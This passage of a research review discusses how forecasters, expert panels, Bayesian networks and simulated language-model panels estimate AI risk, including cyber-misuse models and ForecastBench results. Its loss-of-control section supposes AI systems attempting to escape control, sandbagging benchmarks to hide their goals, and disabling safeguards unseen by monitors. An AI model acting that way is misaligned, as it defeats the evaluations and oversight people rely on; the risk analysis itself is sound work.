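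Someone would also have to decide which questions to link. Competition between AI companies could affect safety research, accidents and regulation, so a realistic network would probably contain many loops, and the software might have to approximate prices as a result. Leaving out links would make the calculations easier but stop traders from expressing some of what they know.

People may disagree about which questions to ask. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* points out that one person might treat "institutional competence" as a single factor, while another considers a government's performance in each crisis separately. The post recommends that people forecast on each other's trees to find where they disagree. A market could let users propose their own links, but it would still have to combine them into one network.

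The hardest part would be getting good estimates of the probability of extinction given each earlier outcome. Suppose traders agree that the chance of a major AI accident by 2030 has risen from 20% to 50%. If they put the chance of extinction at 10% after such an accident and 1% otherwise, the market price for extinction rises from 2.8% to 5.5%. If they use 0.5% and 0.1% instead, it rises from 0.18% to 0.3%. Traders can be paid by 2030 for being right about the accident, but no payment before 2100 can depend on which pair of conditional probabilities was right. A sponsor could use reciprocal scoring for those probabilities and ordinary payouts for everything that resolves sooner, but the estimate of long-term risk would still depend mainly on what forecasters expect other forecasters to think.

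## How have expert panels and Bayesian networks been joined in practice?

Building a Bayesian network means choosing its variables, drawing arrows to show which depend on which, and filling in its probability tables. There is too little data on AI risk to do this automatically, so researchers have turned to panels of experts. They then use the network to calculate what the experts' judgements imply, because people tend to get that arithmetic wrong.

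### Building a network as a group

The natural order is to define the variables, then draw the arrows, then fill in the probability tables. Definitions come first because two people who disagree about how likely it is that "oversight fails" may only mean different things by it. One might mean that inspectors miss a problem, and the other that they find it and nobody acts. The arrows come before the tables because adding an arrow later would mean redoing a finished table.

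BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) is an online platform that takes beginners through this process. A team led from Monash University in Australia developed it for intelligence analysts, with funding from IARPA. Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020), in *BARD*, divide the work into six steps:

1. List the competing hypotheses and the main evidence.
2. Choose the variables and define the values each can take.
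3. Draw the arrows.
4. Fill in the tables, using either percentages or set phrases such as "very likely", which stands for 80–95%.
5. Enter some evidence and check whether the network's answers make sense.
6. Write a report.

At each step in BARD, people have to share their own attempt before they can see anyone else's. They then discuss the differences under pseudonyms, and a facilitator combines their work into a group version. Anyone can go back and revise an earlier step. Unlike a traditional Delphi exercise, BARD has no fixed rounds, so nobody has to wait for the others. However, people see one another's answers directly, which may bring back some of the social pressure that Delphi was designed to remove.

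One of the training problems, about a swimmer named Sam who tests positive for steroids, shows why a network helps. In the problem, 1% of swimmers cheat, and the test catches 95% of cheats but wrongly flags 2% of honest athletes. After one positive result, the probability that Sam cheated is 32%. After a second, it is 96%. When her doctor confirms that she was taking a rare medicine that raises the rate of false positives to 10%, the probability falls to 49%. People often find this hard to work out in their heads because the medicine could explain both results, which makes the second test weaker confirmation than it seemed.

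### Testing BARD

Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, randomly assigned 198 people to 25 teams that used BARD and another 58 to work alone with Google's office software and some training in pen-and-paper probability methods. Everyone worked on three problems over five weeks. Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for explaining the reasons behind them.

| Problem | Points available | BARD teams, mean | Individuals, mean | Difference in standard deviations |
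|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 13 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Kernel error | 34 | 18.3 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack | 38 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 1.4 |

The last column divides the difference by the standard deviation of the individuals' scores. These are very large effects, but the experiment compared teams with people working alone, so some of the advantage may have come from teamwork rather than the networks. About five people were active in each team in a typical week. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the best of five people will score on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. A team that only recognised and submitted its best member's report could therefore have achieved more than half of the advantage on every problem.

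Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that teams with ordinary software would have outperformed the BARD teams, but they didn't have the money to test this. An earlier experiment, *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, is better evidence that the networks themselves help, because everyone in it worked alone. The people who built networks did better than those who didn't, by 0.8 standard deviations. BARD's developers ran both experiments, and nearly half of the participants in the larger one dropped out.

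The main limitation for forecasting ASI is that the problems supplied all the probabilities, so participants never had to estimate one. They only had to work out which numbers mattered and how they fitted together. Korb and colleagues compare a network to a calculator, which gives the right answer if people enter the right numbers. Their results are a good reason to use a network for combining judgements about ASI, but they can't show whether those judgements would be good. The team names this as a priority for further research.

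### SaferAI's cyber models

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has applied a similar combination to a real AI risk. In December 2025 it published a general method and a set of models of criminals and governments using AI for cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the wider danger, based on who attacks, whom they attack and how.
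2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what AI systems can do, such as their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
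6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation to get a range for the yearly damage.

SaferAI breaks the attack's chance of success into a probability for each stage and represents the whole scenario as a Bayesian network.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine of these models. Four cybersecurity experts helped choose the scenarios, and a specialist checked each baseline. The indicators were scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. A panel of nine experts estimated the effects of AI for one of the scenarios, using a version of the IDEA protocol with two rounds of estimates and a discussion in between.

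In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI systems available at the time than in the baseline. It was higher still with an AI system that could reliably complete every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

The human panel covered only one scenario, so language models acting as experts supplied the estimates for the others, and one person checked their answers for implausible values. The seven-in-nine result therefore mostly reflects the language models' estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers so that other experts could say which ones they disagree with, which is harder with a description such as "significant risk".

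### Following one table entry to the final risk

An invented example shows how an expert's answer becomes an estimate of damage. Suppose an attack has two stages, and the table entry is the chance that the second stage succeeds if the first one has. Without AI, that chance is 10%. An expert's best guess is 20% for an attacker whose AI system has a certain benchmark score, and she is 90% confident that the true figure is between 10% and 40%.

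The modeller first turns these three values into a curve that shows how likely each possible figure is. According to Jackson and colleagues, SaferAI uses beta distributions for probabilities. A beta distribution covers only values between 0 and 1, and two numbers, α and β, set its shape:

peak = (α − 1) / (α + β − 2), and mean = α / (α + β)

With α = 5 and β = 17, the peak is at 20%, and 90% of the distribution lies between about 10% and 38%. Two parameters usually can't match three values exactly, but this is close. The mean is 22.7%, slightly above her best guess, because her range extends further above 20% than below it.

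Now suppose there are 20 groups of attackers, each makes five attempts a year, the first stage succeeds half the time, and a successful attack costs $10 million. If p is the table entry, then

expected yearly damage = 20 × 5 × 0.5 × p × $10 million = $500 million × p

Without AI, this is $50 million. For the case with AI, a computer draws thousands of values of p from the curve. A draw of 15% gives $75 million, and one of 30% gives $150 million. The average is about $114 million, and 90% of the results fall between about $50 million and $190 million. In this expert's view, AI adds about $64 million a year.

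The range becomes much wider if she is also unsure how many groups there are. If she thinks 4 and 36 groups are equally likely, whatever the value of p, the average is still $114 million, but the 90% range now runs from about $12 million to $310 million. Similarly, the members of SaferAI's panel differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they do, than about probabilities. They also differed more when they had to imagine AI systems that could solve harder benchmark tasks.

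SaferAI runs the simulation separately for each expert and then pools the results. This avoids the error of multiplying one expert's median by another's.

Because the experts' answers depend on benchmark scores, analysts can also update the estimate for a new AI system by entering its score, without calling the panel back. If the expert's mean for p at that score is 40%, the expected damage rises to $200 million. But the expert still had to guess how success on test tasks translates into success against a real company. And once AI systems can solve every task in a benchmark, their scores stop rising even if the systems keep getting more dangerous.

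### A network for deciding when a risk is too high

SaferAI starts with an attack and calculates the damage, while researchers at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, start with a threshold that AI developers shouldn't cross. Several AI companies have published such thresholds, but the wording is often vague. Microsoft's threshold, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers with low to medium skill, and two assessors could study the same test results and disagree about whether a system provides it.

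*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes breaking a threshold into measurable variables and joining them in a Bayesian network. The final node could give the probabilities that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. The paper's example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal information. One node, with four possible levels, represents how much AI has increased the number of these messages. Its parents could include how easily criminals can get suitable AI tools and how well existing defences detect the messages.

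The tables would combine experts' estimates with data from tests and real incidents. One way is to treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of past cases. In the invented example above, the expert's curve has the same weight as 22 cases, because α and β sum to 22. Suppose investigators then record ten real cases, and the second stage succeeds in six of them. Adding the six successes to α and the four failures to β makes α 11 and β 21, which raises the mean from 22.7% to about 34%. The expert's original estimate has less influence as more cases are added.

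SaferAI's dollar figures are easier to compare with the cost of a safeguard. A threshold gives a clearer signal to act, but someone must still decide how much risk is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues call a societal rather than statistical question. The two approaches are closer mathematically than they first appear. The Berkeley paper argues for Bayesian networks over Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulations typically need historical data, but SaferAI's simulations draw from a Bayesian network and rely heavily on expert judgement.

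### Open questions about structure

Members of both groups ran the 22-expert workshop behind the September 2026 review by Jackson and colleagues. The review's comparison of the two methods therefore comes from people who designed them, although they are frank about the methods' weaknesses.

Most current models describe one typical attack against one set of defences, but defenders respond to attacks and attackers change their tactics, sometimes within hours. Capturing these changes in one network would require nodes for each period, making it much larger. The alternative is to keep the network simple and replace it often, but the participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to do this.

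The participants also disagreed about how detailed a model should be. A detailed network can include more of the ways in which causes interact, but when the evidence is poor, the added detail may only make a guess look more precise. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on the total risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can be enough to justify acting on a danger, but not to conclude that an AI system is safe.

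There was more agreement that the field should build several models instead of looking for a single correct one. Suppose one model estimates the yearly damage from an attack at $20 million and another at $2 billion, but the same safeguard prevents the most damage in both. A company could reasonably choose that safeguard without knowing which figure is closer. This works best if the models are really different. Two models that use the same experts and benchmarks could give the same answer because they share the same mistakes.

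### Open questions about evidence and validation

Benchmarks can show that an AI system has an ability, but not how often people will use that ability or how much harm they will do with it. Scores may also mislead if developers train their systems to do well on the test, or if a system can detect that it is being tested.

Records of real incidents also often don't show whether the attacker used AI, and reports of the same incident can give very different damage figures. The baseline will get harder to estimate as AI becomes a normal part of attackers' work. The only way to measure AI's effect may eventually be to recruit volunteers and give some of them access to it.

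Experts fill these gaps, but few people understand both AI and the relevant field well enough. Jackson and colleagues argue that heavy use of expert judgement is partly a way to make up for weak tests. They warn that relying on it too much moves the uncertainty into people's opinions without reducing it.

Validation is harder still, because there are no past catastrophes to compare the models with. Sensitivity analysis can show which entries most affect a model's results, but those results can be stable and still be wrong.

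A more promising idea is to test one part of a model at a time. Suppose experts think AI doubles a novice's chance of completing some stage of an attack. Researchers could give half of a group of novices access to an AI system, set everyone the same task in a safe environment, and compare the results. Modellers could also write down the assumption behind every entry and the evidence for it, so they know which entries to revise when something changes. Most participants thought modellers should make these revisions when new evidence appears, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, as well as on a regular schedule.

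### Does the method extend to loss of control?

Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and harmful manipulation. They exclude more diffuse problems, such as job losses. They acknowledge that they have tested the method mostly on cyberattacks and that other risks may require changes to it.

In 2022, Pilditch drew a network for loss of control and put numbers in it, but SaferAI's four factors are hard to apply there because they suit events that happen many times. Investigators know of real groups that carry out cyberattacks, for example, and can estimate how often they try and how much money their victims lose. In a loss-of-control scenario, the attackers would be AI systems. The number that would try to escape human control depends on whether training gives them unintended goals, which is one of the main things experts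 disagree about. Experts would also have to estimate the whole risk from scratch, because without AI it is zero and there is no baseline to adjust.

Multiplying the factors can also hide what matters most, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose AI systems make 1,000 attempts to take control, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is one. If the attempts are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all the systems are copies of one model, there might instead be a 0.1% chance that they share an ability that makes every attempt succeed, and a 99.9% chance that every attempt fails. The expected number of successes is still one, but the chance of losing control is only 0.1%. Both cases give the same average damage for ordinary cybercrime, but for a disaster that can happen only once, the independent case is over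 600 times as dangerous.

Benchmark scores, too, are less reliable here than for criminal misuse, because a system with hidden goals might deliberately do badly on a test to seem harmless. A low score could then mean either that the system is weak or that it is good at deception. Benchmarks of ability also don't measure what a system would choose to do without instructions.

The September 2026 paper includes some kinds of loss of control in its scope, but both methods it compares use cyber threats as their main example. Jackson and colleagues point out that loss of control has no equivalent to cybersecurity's shared catalogue of the steps in an attack. They add that the lack of past cases makes it even harder to tell whether a set of scenarios is complete.

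Parts of the method could still be useful, because tests can correct some of the experts' estimates. For example, a panel might estimate that human monitors would miss 20% of an AI system's attempts to disable its safeguards. If the monitors missed 45% in a controlled test, the modeller could change that entry in the network. Nobody can run a similar test of whether humanity would recover after a much more intelligent system had gained power, so that entry would keep the value the experts first gave it.

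## How accurate have human and AI forecasters been?

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 172 questions, and 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025. They covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The same people also estimated the risk of extinction, so the results are a first check on whether to trust their forecasts.

### What the tournament's participants got right and wrong

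The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters in a tournament were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to luck. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, the distance from the middle of a group to its 3rd percentile.

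But individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no expertise. One rule assumes that nothing will change, and the other extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. The average penalty for always answering 0% is also small under the Brier score when the events are rare.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat extrapolating the trend. This is a good reason to prefer a group's median to one member's forecast. It is less reassuring for forecasts of ASI risk, because there is no trend in past catastrophes to extrapolate.

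The participants greatly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
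| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts had therefore given each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1 under Bayes' rule. But a single cause, such as unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, could have produced all four. They would then count as roughly one piece of evidence, favouring the experts' view by perhaps 3 to 1.

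Both groups instead overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore be partly due to a general tendency among experts to expect progress in their own field.

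### Does a good record show whom to believe about extinction?

The tournament's AI experts gave extinction from AI a probability about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on those questions therefore gives readers no reason to side with either group.

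This weakens the argument, sometimes made by sceptics, that people should trust the low estimates because they come from forecasters with proven records. It also suggests that weighting participants by their scores on these questions would do little to settle the disagreement.

This result doesn't rule out a link between skill and risk estimates, because luck strongly affects anyone's score on 38 questions. Suppose the true correlation between short-term skill and lower risk estimates is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores comes from skill. The expected correlation between scores and lower risk estimates would then be 0.15, and a standard statistical test with 169 participants would miss it about half the time.

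More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, and some should distinguish the groups better. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Later forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters in late 2025 had seen three more years of rapid progress but still underestimated AI progress on a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP panellists predicted the best AI score on its hard problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

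That result is less impressive than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three. A model that solves 15% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 6% of the time. Even so, under its rules the question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the median forecast was wrong.

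The length of software tasks that AI can complete also nearly reached the panel's forecast months early. Another LEAP survey, published in February 2026, asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. By July 2026, the best AI systems had nearly caught up with superforecasters.

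Prediction platforms have a good record on questions in general. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined forecasts made hours to years ahead on about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the forecasts generally matched how often events happened across 12 subject areas, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

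A platform can be well calibrated overall while making large errors about AI. Suppose it gives a 20% chance to each of 1,000 events, 50 of which concern AI progress. If 190 of the other 950 events happen and 20 of the 50 AI events do, the overall rate is 21%, close to the forecast, even though the AI events happened twice as often as the platform predicted.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Its most recent example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven of the most famous problems in mathematics.

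The article gives two possible explanations for these misses. One is that they amount to a single mistake, because progress in one AI ability usually comes with progress in others. Good forecasters sometimes make a large mistake, and they may do better in future. The other is that the forecasters' usual method, which is to start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly, doesn't work for AI. Better forecasts came from people who reasoned from a theory, such as the theory that larger models trained on more data would keep improving.

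The single-mistake explanation fits the 2022 tournament well but is less convincing for LEAP, whose members had time to correct the mistake and still underestimated progress. However, lists of failed forecasts exaggerate the pattern of underestimation because they leave out cases where people were right or expected too much. If forecasters do keep underestimating the speed of progress, they have probably also underestimated the risk by their own reasoning, since LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely if progress is rapid.

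### Forecasts over 5 to 25 years

Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within a year. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from ones that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Both horizons are short compared with the more than 26,000 days until 2100.

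An experiment on ten-year forecasts takes ten years. Researchers can look at old predictions instead, but Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many are too vague to score. The data needed to score the precise ones may also be unavailable. Writers on the subject have tended to choose a few successes or failures that support their existing view.

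Tetlock and colleagues avoided these problems by asking for numerical probabilities at the start. They asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare within 5, 10 and 25 years that they had nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group specialised in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group specialised in border disputes and secession.

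| | Spread of nuclear weapons | Changes to borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible changes that happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Score for giving every question the average rate | about 0.08 | about 0.13 |
| Specialists' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Other forecasters' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 45% | 27% |

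The nuclear specialists had less than half the error of someone who knew only the average rate. They also raised fewer false alarms than the other forecasters, so their accuracy didn't come just from predicting danger everywhere. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage. Error grew with time on both subjects, but about 2.5 times as fast for borders.

These results show that some people can forecast some things decades ahead. But the researchers chose slow-changing subjects with known warning signs, and they describe the years covered as a "placid period of history". The samples were small, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. Participants also had to give probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) suggests that expecting things to change more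 slowly than people think helps with short-term forecasts but may hurt longer ones.

The 1997 group's forecasts of nuclear war are the closest to a forecast of ASI catastrophe, because nobody had a record of such wars to learn from. On average, the specialists in nuclear weapons gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. But if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 over the two periods that had ended by 2022, compared with 0.73 for the others.

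Superforecasters who give AI catastrophe a low probability score slightly better than the AI experts each year that no catastrophe happens, but a single catastrophe would outweigh decades of these small gains. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such questions because it penalizes forecasters more heavily for dismissing an event that then happens.

The specialists' better record also doesn't help with the longest forecasts, because their estimates were almost the same as the others'. They gave nuclear war a 29% chance within 50 years and a 40% chance within 100, while the others gave it 30% and 42%.

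### How ForecastBench compares AI with people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions about events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that the systems therefore can't have learned the answers in training. The first version, described in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), gave AI models, members of the public and superforecasters 1,000 questions drawn at random from a larger collection. The best models did only about as well as the public's median forecast.

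Each question is either a "dataset" question, drawn from regularly updated records of things like share prices, armed conflicts and economic statistics, or a "market" question, drawn from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket or the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

New AI systems answer different questions from those superforecasters answered in 2024, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.10 in 2024, on questions where a basic forecasting method scored 0.15. A new AI system scores 0.08, but on easier questions where the same method scores 0.12. The AI has the lower score, but the superforecasters beat the basic method by 0.05 and the AI beat it by only 0.04.

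In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to combine them. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. In April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), the best AI's Brier score on these questions was still about 50% worse than the superforecasters' (0.059 compared with 0.039).

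*AI reaches human superforecaster range*, from the AI company Lightning Rod, acknowledges that the superforecasters' median still ranked first overall. The institute's claim of parity means the remaining gap could be luck. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still fall at least this far behind about 41% of the time. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are compatible with equal skill, but also with a human lead too small for the test to detect.

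Seventeen AI systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, but that leaderboard uses only dataset questions, where processing a lot of data quickly is a large advantage. The institute warns that its comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues the test measures superforecasters at their weakest. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives, but in 2024 they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The article also says many market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really questions about data.

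Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to play down AI's progress. But some of its objections don't depend on trusting the company. The institute itself acknowledges the problem with the old human forecasts, and some superforecasters on the LEAP panel had raised similar doubts about the test months earlier.

Its most serious objection is that AI systems may just copy the market price. ForecastBench gives them the current price for market questions, and an earlier analysis by the institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, compared ForecastBench's 527 forecasters with those prices, using results up to 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price and none reliably did better. If hundreds of forecasters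 were all exactly as good as the price, about one in 20 would seem to beat it by luck in a standard test, so Dominus required stronger evidence than usual.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the market price, so copying that price doesn't give AI an advantage over the superforecasters specifically. But it does limit what we can infer from the scores about ASI risk. An AI system that can match a good market price has shown that it can recognise and use other people's forecasts, and there is no good market price for extinction by 2100.

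### Contests between people and AI

Live contests are a useful second test because the human forecasts are recent. In Metaculus's FutureEval project, AI forecasting programs, or bots, compete with Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their skill (Metaculus, 2026). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites these contests as evidence that people still lead "by a large margin", but later results do not support that claim.

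In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots. The bots' score relative to the Pros was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (zero would be a tie). The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. But the four most accurate individual forecasters were all human, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Weak bots make the combined forecast worse, and adding more bots doesn't remove mistakes they all share.

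On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. This suggests that good AI forecasts will soon be cheap and widely available.

The contest had hundreds of entrants, but they weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions covered about four months. Even a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the competing companies, describes recent tournament successes as "more like exhibition results" in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026).

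Claims about accuracy need more caution when they are based on forecasts of past events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, examines one in which a language model narrowly beat a human crowd on 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The model's Brier score was 0.0934 and the crowd's was 0.0952. The model won only after the researchers corrected its calibration, which improved its score from 0.0999, and they didn't do the same for the crowd. The model may also have found information online that was published after the date it was supposed to be forecasting from.

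None of these contests tests conditional forecasts, which matter a great deal for ASI. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test whether AI can predict the effects of decisions. Researchers can replay a saved game many times after changing one decision, which lets them measure its true effect in a way they can't for an AI treaty.

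### Language models as expert panels

Language models can also replace experts in structured elicitation. A three-round Delphi study usually takes three or four months, while a computer can run a simulated one whenever new evidence appears. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested how good the results are in *Scalable Delphi*. They gave a language model five roles, such as a malware specialist and an intelligence analyst. These simulated experts went through the usual Delphi rounds, which another copy of the model organised.

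In the first test, Lorenz and Fritz used published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one AI agent's success rate and had the panel estimate it from the other agents' rates in a single round. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about five or six percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels could barely tell strong agents from weak ones. Their estimates had relied on prior knowledge of these AI models, and nobody has comparable knowledge of ASI.

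The simulated experts were also overconfident. The plausible ranges they gave included the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

In the second test, Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies that had used human experts:

- **Malware.** Experts estimated how much AI of different abilities would help someone create malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.
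- **Ransomware.** In SaferAI's study of attacks that lock a victim's files for money, the simulated panels agreed well with people on probabilities but less well on quantities, such as the number of attackers.
- **Sea level.** For 2050, with high warming, both models' median estimate of the rise from melting ice sheets was about half the human experts' 120 millimetres. For 2300, the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

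Agreement was therefore best for small changes from a known starting point and worst for distant or extreme cases, and a forecast of ASI catastrophe is both distant and extreme.

The ransomware study also shows an advantage of simulated panels, which is that researchers can read the models' reasoning and rerun a question. The instructions said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the amount paid by those who do pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the models' reasoning, clarified the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6% of the human median. But the disagreement with the human panel had revealed that there was a problem, and many questions would have no human panel for comparison.

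In SaferAI's own comparison, Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts predicted a lower total risk than the nine human experts did, and that the gap grew with the difficulty of the tasks the AI could do. The simulated experts were also more certain, especially about the most capable AI. A company that relied on them could therefore underestimate the risk most when it is highest. There is no simple correction, because the direction of the error depends on the model. In Lorenz and Fritz's version, Claude Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases in the number of attackers than the human experts did.

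### Why five simulated experts may count as one

Giving a language model different roles does little to make its opinions independent. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that answers from the same model in different roles differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and by 0.5 points after each role had seen a summary of the others' answers. Answers from different models in the same role differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. The final agreement within a panel therefore mostly reflects the use of a single model. They recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from differences between models.

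If the errors of five simulated experts have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their estimates reduces the expected squared error by only 8%, compared with 80% for five people with independent errors.

Using models from several companies helps, but the companies train them on much of the same text, including many of the published surveys and essays about AI risk. If five models all put the chance of an AI catastrophe near 5%, they may be repeating a well-known survey result, in which case counting them as five independent forecasts would give that survey too much weight.

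### No test yet of distant, rare events

AI systems that forecast well are too new to have a record over many years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge on questions that span years, but nobody has tested this rigorously. Scoring forecasts of rare events reliably takes thousands of outcomes, even on short-term questions.

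Researchers could avoid some of the wait by training a model only on old text. Astral Codex Ten describes removing an AI's knowledge of modern events and having it forecast them as the ideal experiment. For example, a model that knew nothing after 1950 could forecast the following 50 years, and researchers could immediately score its forecasts of wars, inventions and economic growth. But in those years no one built a machine more intelligent than people and humanity did not go extinct, so even an excellent score would not test the model's forecast of an ASI catastrophe.

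## What can decision-makers do with such uncertain numbers?

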